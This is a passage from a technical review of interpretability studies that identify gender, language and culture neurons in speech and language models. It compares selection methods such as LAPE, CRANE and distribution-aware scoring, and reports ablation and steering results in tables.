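| Small transformer (2,304) | 15% (98.3, 97.4) | 75% (57.5, 55.7) | 50% (36.0, 33.5) |
| Large transformer (9,216) | 10% (98.1, 88.0) | 50% (76.4, 72.5) | 15% (38.1, 31.5) |

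In the dialect network, 555 random neurons (5% of the network) did almost as well on gender as the 555 selected ones, so gender is easy to find throughout that network. The large transformer comes closest to having special gender neurons, since its top 10% beat a random 10% by ten percentage points.

A small set of neurons can also mean that there was little information to find. The probe needed only 5% of the speaker-recognition network's neurons for dialect, but even with all of them it was right 39.1% of the time, compared with 23.1% for always giving the most common answer. The size of the set also depends on the probe as well as the network. Antverg and Belinkov found this problem with such neuron rankings in BERT.

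Chowdhury and colleagues report that about 40% of the speaker-recognition network's neurons for voice identity were also gender neurons. The gender set contained half the network, so that overlap is no more than chance would produce. It therefore doesn't support their interpretation that recognizing speakers depends on gender, though the interpretation is plausible.

Fewer than a third of the speakers in the dialect network's training data were women, and gender was easier to read from this network than from the speaker-recognition network. Of two smaller versions of the dialect network, the one trained on equal numbers of men and women in each dialect carried less gender information in its upper layers. In the unbalanced data, a speaker's gender may have helped the network identify the dialect.

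### Erasing the neurons for one gender

Chowdhury and colleagues measured what a probe could read from the networks, but did not test whether the networks used that information. Lin, Lin and colleagues tested this directly in a transformer called MelHuBERT in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024). For each short slice of speech, they counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was among the largest 1% in its layer. They put a neuron in the female group if it was active more often than chance for at least 80% of speech sounds when women spoke them, and did not meet the same standard for men. They chose the male group in the same way.

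They then trained the model to identify speakers and erased the output vectors of one group's neurons. The table gives the rise in the error rate, in percentage points.

| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female group | 4.1 | 18.6 |

Each group of neurons serves as a control for the other. If erasing any active neurons damaged the model in general, both rows would show similar losses for men and women. The erasure results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, although they concern groups of neurons and not any single one. They also don't show what the neurons detect. Many of the gender neurons were also selective for pitch, and women's voices are higher on average. Recordings of women with low voices and men with high ones could show whether the neurons respond to gender or only to pitch.

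Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, checked whether such neurons keep their meaning across datasets, which neuron 221 in BERT did not. They studied a general audio transformer with 36,864 neurons, trained without labels. To select neurons, they used activation probability entropy, which is low when a neuron is active for only a few categories. They found neurons for female and male speakers using recordings of celebrities, then repeated the search with recordings of actors performing emotions. The neurons found for each gender in one dataset overlapped mainly with those found for the same gender in the other. A network of the same design trained on labelled sounds showed almost no such overlap.

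The same method found neurons shared by several languages. German and English had many in common, as did Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that this is because languages in the same family sound similar, but Russian is not a Romance language, unlike the other three in its group. Recording conditions are another possible cause, since Chowdhury and colleagues could tell satellite, studio-quality and telephone recordings apart with at least 85% accuracy in all four of their networks.

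Kawamura and colleagues also silenced 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, which made the model worse at recognizing those two emotions. Silencing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. They did not run this test on the gender or language neurons.

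## Neurons tied to particular languages

A model that predicts the next word has to track which language a text is in, because the same letters can lead to different words in French and in English. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for single neurons that track the language. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Using passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, they averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and trained linear probes that could use only one neuron. They found a neuron that was active almost only in French text. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average in French, so they checked this neuron's activation on every token as well.

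In the smallest model, setting a single neuron tied to French to zero throughout raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on French passages by 8% on average and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the effect shrank roughly in line with one neuron's share of the total.

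The French neuron also fires on French names and other words closely associated with France when they appear in non-French text, so "French language" is not quite the right label. A similar neuron for the programming language Go responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so these neurons do more than detect particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they help a model distinguish different uses of the same token.

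### Activation probability entropy

A probe needs a separate search for each language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that compares all the languages at once, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on text in each language (they used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language) and record the share of tokens on which each neuron is active, meaning above zero.
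2. Divide each neuron's shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the result, LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the normalized share for language k.
4. Drop neurons that are rarely active in every language. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of all the activation shares, which in LLaMA-2 70B means that a neuron must be active on at least 51.5% of the tokens in some language.
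5. Keep the neurons with the lowest scores, up to 1% of the model's total, and assign each one to every language in which it passes the cutoff.

Suppose a neuron is active on 72% of French tokens, 4% of Spanish tokens and 4% of Chinese tokens. The normalized shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05), or 0.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

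Suppose another neuron is active on 0.9% of French tokens and 0.05% of Spanish and Chinese ones. Its normalized shares are the same, so it also scores 0.39, even though it may respond only to one common word. A neuron that fired on a single token in the collection would score 0, the lowest possible value. Without the cutoff in step 4, these rarely active neurons would fill the top of the ranking.

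A neuron tied to more than one language can also have a low score. With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores 1.95, while one equally active in French and Spanish and silent in the other five scores only 0.69. LAPE would count the second neuron as specific to both languages, as Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. The score also depends on which languages the researchers include. If French were the only Romance language in the set, a neuron that responds to all Romance languages would look specific to French. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

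### Silencing and raising language neurons

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to seven languages. In LLaMA-2 70B they found about 23,000 language neurons out of 2.29 million. English had 836, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They set the neurons for one language at a time to zero, asked the model general questions in each language, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the ratings for four languages.

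| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Silencing random neurons made little difference, so the chosen ones matter, but they are less specific to one language than their labels suggest. Silencing the Spanish neurons lowered performance in French by 1.62 points and in Spanish by 1.50, and silencing the Japanese neurons lowered performance in Chinese slightly more than in Japanese. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share characters.

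In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. When they silenced its Simplified Chinese neurons, it began with the same sentence as before, but in Traditional characters, and then mixed in English. The first sentence kept its meaning, although they present the example as severe damage to the model's Chinese.

Raising the neurons' activation had the opposite effect. LLaMA-2 often responds in English to prompts in other languages. Raising a language's neurons to their average activation for that language increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. Ratings of the answers' content changed much less, from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and from 3.70 to 3.57 for Vietnamese.

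Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over each text. For each target language, they ranked the neurons by average precision, which is high when the texts that activate a neuron most are nearly all in that language. They kept the top 1,000 neurons and the bottom 1,000, whose outputs tend to be lower for the target language than for the others. The sets for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%.

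To steer a model, they fixed these 2,000 neurons at their median values for the target language and had the model generate text without a prompt. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that were in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
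| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

Llama 2 was harder to steer than XGLM and BLOOM, possibly because about 90% of its training data was English, while the other two are multilingual by design. In BLOOM, intervening on the top 1,000 neurons for Chinese lowered the rate of Chinese output from 6% to 1%, while intervening on the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. Neurons that become less active for a language can therefore matter more than those that fire for it, and LAPE is poorly suited to finding the less active ones.

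Kojima and colleagues also asked Llama 2 to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu into "a target language", without naming one. Without intervention, the model repeated the English sentence. It translated the sentence into German when they held the German neurons fixed, and into French when they held the French neurons fixed. Fixing the neurons determined the output language but left the content to the prompt.

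Both groups found most language neurons near the beginning and end of the network. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation of meaning and the late layers convert it back into words. These layers are also the closest to the input and output tokens, so the same pattern would appear if the neurons mostly detected and produced particular tokens.

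### Forcing a language

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, extended this work to 21 languages and to newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse. Using LAPE, they found most of the language neurons in the later layers, without the early-layer peak found in LLaMA-2. Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, shared 290 in Llama-3.1-8B, more than two-thirds of each language's set. Languages with their own scripts had larger sets that overlapped little with those of Latin-script languages. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, compared with 61 for English.

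To test control, they asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in a different one. They turned off the neurons for the language of the question. For each neuron i of the target language, they added its average activation in that language, bᵢ, instead of replacing the current value:

new activation = old activation + bᵢ

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation preserves its variation from token to token, while replacing the activation erases that variation. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. "Difference of averages" means adding the neuron's average activation for the target language minus its average for the other 20 languages.

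| Method | Target neurons raised | Question's neurons also turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Difference of averages | 37.5 | 51.2 |
| Addition | 43.3 | 55.4 |

The best method still failed almost half the time. It worked better for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German than for those rarer in the training data. The researchers measured only which language the answers were in and say that the quality of the answers needs more study.

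Gurgurov and colleagues also turned off the neurons for several languages in succession while asking 70 questions in English. With the English neurons off, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off too, most of the switched answers were in Russian. After the researchers turned off Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, the model used Russian, Arabic and Chinese. After they turned off German, Russian and Arabic, it used Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. They call this a "fallback" mechanism, but it need not be a special one. If tokens from several languages have high scores at each step, lowering the scores for the top language will let the model choose the next-highest. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout, so LAPE did not find all the neurons that favour those languages.

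### Do language neurons help with tasks?

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) report that changing the activations of language neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo improved accuracy for low-resource languages by less than one percentage point overall. They used two standard tests. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage. If these neurons held a model's competence in a language, raising their activations might have helped more.

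Gurgurov and colleagues disagree, reporting gains of up to 10–20% for some pairs of languages, usually related ones, although many pairs showed no change. They attribute the disagreement to their wider range of languages, their use of addition instead of replacement, and the absence of training on the tasks.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. Gurgurov and colleagues found the most consistent gains in translation and question answering, where the model must write in the right language. The effects were mixed on XNLI and Belebele, a reading test with multiple-choice answers. A translation into the wrong language scores close to zero, so pushing a model towards the right language can raise its translation score without improving its understanding.

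*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives another reason why language-specific neurons might not be the ones that matter for understanding. It describes neurons that move a model's internal state between the regions used for different languages, and finds them essential for reasoning. Many of them are not specific to any language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

### Selecting neurons by what the model needs

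LAPE selects neurons by when they are active. In January 2026, Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, proposed selecting them by what they contribute to the output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the model's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. Running this on many texts gives each neuron a distribution of relevance scores R for each language. Le and Li summarize the distribution by its kurtosis:

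kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It is high when most scores are near the average and a few are extreme. They chose neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others, then set them to zero in LLaMA-2 7B. Each random set in the table has as many neurons as the CRANE set above it. The figures are the percentages of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in each language, where guessing would score 25%.

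| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Silencing the neurons LAPE selects never lowered a score by more than 1.2 points, a smaller drop than silencing the random sets usually caused. This is good evidence that LAPE's neurons contribute little to answering these questions.

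CRANE's neurons matter more, but the results for English and Chinese do not support calling them language-specific. Disabling the Chinese set reduced performance in Chinese less than disabling random neurons did. Disabling the English set removed about half of the model's margin over guessing in English and about three-quarters of its margin in Vietnamese. These neurons seem to be useful for the task in any language, and the model's margin in Vietnamese was smaller to begin with.

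The Vietnamese set is more convincing. When Le and Li silenced the same neurons in the chat version of the model, its score fell by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. CRANE finds neurons that the model needs, but the model may also need neurons with high kurtosis in one language for other languages.

### Negative activations

LAPE also counts only whether a neuron's activation is above zero, not how large it is. A neuron that always outputs about 3 in English and about 1 in six other languages identifies English perfectly, but it gets the highest possible entropy because it is active on every token. A neuron that is silent in English and equally active in the other six languages scores 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95, so LAPE excludes it too.

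*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), published in September, sets out a method that uses the whole range of activations. For each neuron, the researchers build a histogram of its activations in each of seven languages. They then measure how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the density of activation v in language k. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no activation values in common. The method then divides the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. If that overlap is low enough, the method keeps the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. The neuron counts as a single-language neuron if that group contains only one language.

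To test the neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rise per neuron for the target language was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE on Wikipedia text and 5.4 times as large on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. Loss for the other languages barely rose. As a control, they shifted random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, which raised loss only about 1% as much. The results also held for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

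Part of the advantage comes from the kind of intervention. Setting the neurons to zero, as Tang and colleagues did, gives much smaller differences. The table shows the rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

| Language | LAPE, set to zero | New method, set to zero | LAPE, replaced by average | New method, replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
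| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |

When the neurons are zeroed, the new method's average damage per neuron is about 2.4 times LAPE's, rather than 4.9 times. The new method is still more efficient, but the higher ratio depends on an intervention that favors it.

The English row shows why zero is a poor replacement value for some neurons. About 70% of the English neurons found by the new method have a negative average activation in English and are typically more active in other languages. Setting them to zero changes almost nothing in English text because they are already close to zero there. Raising them to their average for other languages makes the model behave as though the text were not English.

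The researchers used this to switch the output from English to other languages. Using the negative English neurons produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive English neurons and 1% for LAPE's 61 English neurons. This fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that the bottom-ranked neurons could matter more than the top-ranked ones. For switching into English, the positive neurons (96%) and LAPE's (97%) did better than the negative ones (71%). LAPE can be good enough for steering alone. In a test that adjusted the neurons of the source and target languages together, both methods switched Llama-3.1-8B's output 99.8% of the time.

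Chinese did badly for a different reason. The method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone because it assigned 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese to groups of languages, most often the pair of Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons for that pair raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

In gated models such as Llama, LAPE is normally applied only to a neuron's gate, not to the product that the neuron passes on. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so counting its positive values gives almost no information about language. When the researchers applied LAPE to the product in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5. With their own method, the ratio fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

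### Language, script or familiar words

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested what LAPE's neurons respond to by changing the script but not the language. They used software to convert sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet, then ran LAPE separately on the original and romanized versions. They compared the two sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

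If the neurons represented Hindi as a language, the two sets should be much the same, but in Llama-3.2-1B their similarity was typically below 0.3. The romanized text did not activate the English neurons either, so the model was not just processing it as English. Larger models gave similar results even though they could translate romanized text reasonably well, so they could process a language without using the neurons that LAPE had assigned to its usual script.

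Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is somewhat too strong, because two sets of 100 neurons with a similarity of 0.3 share 46. LAPE's cutoffs also exaggerate the difference, because a neuron that is active on 56% of tokens in one script and 54% in the other can pass a threshold in the first and miss it in the second. Software-romanized Hindi is also unusual text. Serbian, which people routinely write in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, would be a fairer test.

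The researchers then shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script and vocabulary. This changed the sets of neurons much less, and the similarity was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The neurons LAPE selects therefore depend far more on what the words look like than on grammar.

Script can't be the whole explanation, however. French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use the Latin alphabet, yet the distribution-aware method found hundreds of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for each of the first three, and 199 for Vietnamese. These neurons could be responding to common words and spellings, or to broader context that indicates the language, as the Go neuron does with "return". Nobody has separated these explanations well for the large sets of neurons that LAPE selects. A useful test would be to see whether the neurons respond differently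 to a word spelled the same in two languages, such as "table" in English and French, depending on the surrounding text.

Verma and colleagues did find some information beyond script. Probes for a language's family and grammar worked best on neurons that LAPE had selected in both scripts. But the neurons specific to one script had a larger effect on the output. When the researchers set the native-script Hindi neurons to their average activations for English, Llama-3.2-1B switched to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons shared by both scripts had only a small effect.

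Five groups have changed a model's output language by changing these neurons, which is strong evidence that the neurons help determine it. There is much less evidence that they hold what a model knows or understands in that language. Altering the neurons found by the distribution-aware method raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss on Wikipedia text in the target language by an average of 1.2, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell to less than a third of its former value. But on Belebele, where the model only has to choose an answer, the same intervention lowered accuracy in the target language by an average of 4.9 points from an average of 47.0%, so the model kept more than three-quarters of its margin over guessing.

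Nearly all of this evidence concerns sets of dozens to thousands of neurons. Apart from Gurnee and colleagues' ablations, none of these experiments shows that a single neuron matters much. Listing the neurons a model uses for a language may not even be the most informative way to describe how it handles that language. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained separate copies of a model to translate Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The copies used largely the same neurons, but the patterns of activity in their upper layers had become incompatible. Averaging the weights of copies that translated into different languages mostly ruined the translations.

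Changing the output language can also change a model's description of itself. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B in Russian where it was from and forced a German answer, the answer was that it came from Germany. When they asked its name in French and forced a Korean answer, the answer was a Korean name. The German neurons might carry an association with Germany, or the model might have continued a German sentence in the most common way. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to vary the culture while keeping the language fixed.

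## Neurons tied to particular cultures

Text about Danish life is mostly in Danish, so a neuron that fires on it may be responding only to the language. People who share a language can also belong to different cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Two studies from 2025 looked for neurons that respond to culture and not just language, and found them in different parts of the network.

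### Subtracting the language neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, combined 69 public datasets into a collection called MUREL, with 85.2 million tokens for six cultures. Each culture is tied to one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. MUREL includes proverbs, poems, slang, and statements based on the World Values Survey, such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

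They ran two searches on the MLP neurons of four models, both using activation probability entropy. The first used Wikipedia text in each language and gave a set of language neurons, L. The second used 10 million tokens per culture from MUREL and gave a set of culture neurons, C. In each search they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. For each culture m and its language k, they then removed the language neurons from the culture neurons:

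pure culture neurons = Cₘ \ Lₖ

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

To test these neurons, Namazifard and Galke set them to zero and measured the change in perplexity on held-out MUREL text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A model that splits its probability equally among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the pure neurons raised perplexity by about 76.3% as much as removing all the culture neurons. Perplexity for other cultures barely changed, and removing random neurons had almost no effect.

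They conclude that much of a model's cultural knowledge is separate from its language processing. But the test can't show this, because the text used to test Danish culture is written in Danish. A neuron that helps the model choose Danish verb endings would also help it predict Danish proverbs. Measuring the damage on Danish Wikipedia, or on English text about Denmark, would help distinguish cultural knowledge from language processing.

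Namazifard and Galke also found no neuron common to all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. However, their method would have rejected any neuron that was equally active in all six, because such a neuron has the highest possible entropy.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtraction removes a neuron only if it passes the cutoff in both searches. A neuron in the lowest 0.9% on MUREL and the lowest 1.1% on Wikipedia therefore counts as a pure culture neuron, even though it behaves almost identically on both.

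The two sets of texts also differ in style, since Wikipedia is formal prose while MUREL includes slang, dialogue and dialect. A neuron for informal Danish could be active throughout the Danish part of MUREL but rarely on Wikipedia, so the subtraction would not remove it, even though it is a language neuron.

Entropy also misses neurons that become less active in a particular language, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows. This probably matters less here, because the search for culture neurons uses the same score and would usually miss them too.

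Subtraction can also remove too much. If a neuron responds to Danish and also carries facts about Denmark, it is in both sets, so subtraction removes it. No choice of cutoff solves this, because culture and language never vary separately in MUREL. To separate the two, researchers would need texts from Spain and Mexico in the same language, or texts about Denmark in several languages.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 12B and got a much weaker result. Only 60 of the 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of the 477 German ones remained after the subtraction. Silencing these pure neurons had little effect on perplexity. Silencing any of the sets, including the language neurons, made no significant difference to the model's answers to English questions about these cultures. The researchers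 suspect that most of the culture neurons are really language neurons. They used a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, while Namazifard and Galke used the base model, and other settings may have differed.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, kept the language fixed by asking three models questions in English about photographs from 25 cultural groups. They then silenced 1% of the MLP neurons, selected for one group at a time. When they selected neurons by entropy, accuracy fell no more for the matching group than for the others. In LLaVA, one of the three models, it fell by 4.4 percentage points for both.

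Zhao and colleagues had more success with a margin score than with entropy. The score is how often a neuron is active for its top culture minus how often it is active for the runner-up. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing the neurons selected this way lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for the matching group and 0.6 for the others. In LLaVA, the drops were 1.4 and 0.6 points. So some neurons seem selective for culture when the language stays the same, but the researchers did not find them using entropy. Their version of the entropy method chose the most frequently active neurons from a low-entropy pool, so this is not an exact test of Namazifard and Galke's method.

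### Scoring neurons by their effect on answers

Yamamoto and colleagues took a different approach in their main experiment, choosing neurons by how much they contribute to correct answers. They used BLEnD, a set of multiple-choice questions in English about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. One asks for a common snack among preschool children in the UK. They used questions about food, work and sport to find neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. The score for a neuron at one token is

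score = n × ∂P/∂n

where n is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. Like the score that Schwettmann and colleagues used for captions, it estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. If n is 2 and P rises by 0.03 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.06. If n is −2 and P falls by 0.03 for each unit, the score is also 0.06, so this method can find neurons that work through negative activations. The researchers took each neuron's highest score across the tokens of a question, then added these up over all the questions.

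A neuron could score highly because it helps with multiple-choice questions in general, so the study subtracted the neuron's score on the same answer options without the question. A neuron could also score highly because it recognizes country names. To correct for this, the study created short reading exercises whose answer is always a country in the passage, and discarded the 1% of neurons that contributed most to answering them.

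The second control was essential for some models. Silencing the selected neurons cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the reading exercises from 100% to 0% without this control, but only to 96% with it.

The researchers call the remaining neurons "culture-general". Gemma 3 12B had 8,087 of them, or 0.7% of the units searched, which included MLP neurons and some units in attention layers. The table shows scores before and after silencing them, and after silencing the same number of random neurons. The first four tests concern culture: everyday life (BLEnD), cultural knowledge (CulturalBench), etiquette (NormAd) and survey answers (WorldValuesBench). In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

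| Test | Chance | Gemma 3 12B | Culture neurons off | Random off | Llama-3.1-8B | Culture neurons off | Random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| CulturalBench | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| WorldValuesBench | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
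| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

In Gemma, silencing the culture neurons removed two-thirds of the model's margin over guessing on BLEnD but only 8% of its margin on CommonsenseQA. The neurons were much less specific in Llama, which lost 80% of its margin on BLEnD and 44% on CommonsenseQA.

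QNLI and MRPC are weak controls because a model can answer them from the given text, without recalling any facts. The neurons might therefore store factual knowledge in general, not just cultural knowledge. Questions about chemistry or astronomy would be a better comparison.

The neurons do not seem to be tied to English, even though the researchers found them with English questions. When Gemma had to give short answers in each culture's own language, silencing these neurons lowered its accuracy from 51.1% to 42.8%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 49.1%.

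### Neurons for one country

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. They kept a neuron if it was among the top 0.3% of neurons for a country and its score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above its average across all 16 countries. This is a loose definition of "specific", because if a neuron's scores follow a bell curve, about five of the 16 countries would pass the second test.

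Silencing the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most in nearly every model. Spain came second, with an average rank of 3.8 out of 16, which the researchers attribute to the two countries' historical connection. But Indonesia was close behind at 4.0. It also ranked 4.0 when they silenced the neurons for Iran, ahead of Iran's neighbour Azerbaijan at 4.8. The questions about Indonesia may simply be easy to disrupt.

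No single neuron represented a whole culture. The top neuron for Iran in Gemma had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran that the model answered confidently. The top culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29% of the confidently answered questions across all the countries. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that these neurons hold pieces of knowledge rather than acting as a switch that selects which culture the model considers.

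### Fine-tuning around the culture neurons

The researchers then tested whether knowing where these neurons are could help protect cultural knowledge during further training. They fine-tuned Gemma on QNLI or MRPC, updating only about 10% of its weights. Its scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when they updated the seven MLP layers with the most culture-general neurons. When they instead updated parts of the network with no such neurons, the scores hardly changed and the model still improved at the task it was learning.

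Updating either set of layers did little damage to the cultural scores when the training steps were small, but much more, eventually, when they were larger. The two sets also differ in layer type and depth. The first contains only MLP layers in the first third of the network, while the second is mostly attention layers, plus two late MLP layers. Updating the first set might therefore have damaged factual knowledge of any kind.

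### Upper layers or middle layers

Namazifard and Galke found most of their culture neurons in the upper layers, with a second peak near the bottom of Llama 2. Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the lower to middle layers. In Gemma, which has 48 layers, almost half of the culture-general neurons were in layers 7 and 9 to 14.

Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement. Both studies used versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the disagreement remained when Yamamoto and colleagues ran both methods on the same copy of Gemma. The entropy-based method placed the neurons for China in deeper layers than their own method did.

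The selection method explains at least part of it. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their search using each neuron's average score across tokens instead of its highest, and changed nothing else. The search selected neurons in very early and very late layers instead. Silencing these neurons lowered Gemma's BLEnD score only from 64.2% to 59.5%.

Suppose a question has 60 tokens. One neuron scores 0.5 on the word "snack" and 0 elsewhere, while another scores 0.02 on every token. The first has the higher maximum, but its average is only 0.008, which is lower than the second's. Entropy also depends on activity across all tokens. Nearly every token in a Danish text is Danish, but only a few may relate to Danish culture. Counting all tokens equally therefore favours language neurons, many of which are near the network's input or output.

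The data may also affect where culture neurons are found. Using only English questions, Zhao and colleagues found that the culture neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B clustered in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, even though they selected the neurons by activation. But the locations varied with the model and the selection method, and the paper's introduction describes them as mid-to-late. Applying the gradient score to MUREL and entropy to BLEnD in the same model would be a clearer test, which neither of the two original studies did.

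Different layers may handle different parts of the task. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese speaker, a white American speaker or either one for a talk on feng shui. In each of eight models, they found two or three attention heads in layers 7 to 16 that help link a cultural item to the associated group. Blocking that link in these heads weakened the models' tendency to favour the associated group by 9% to 23%, while blocking it in random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

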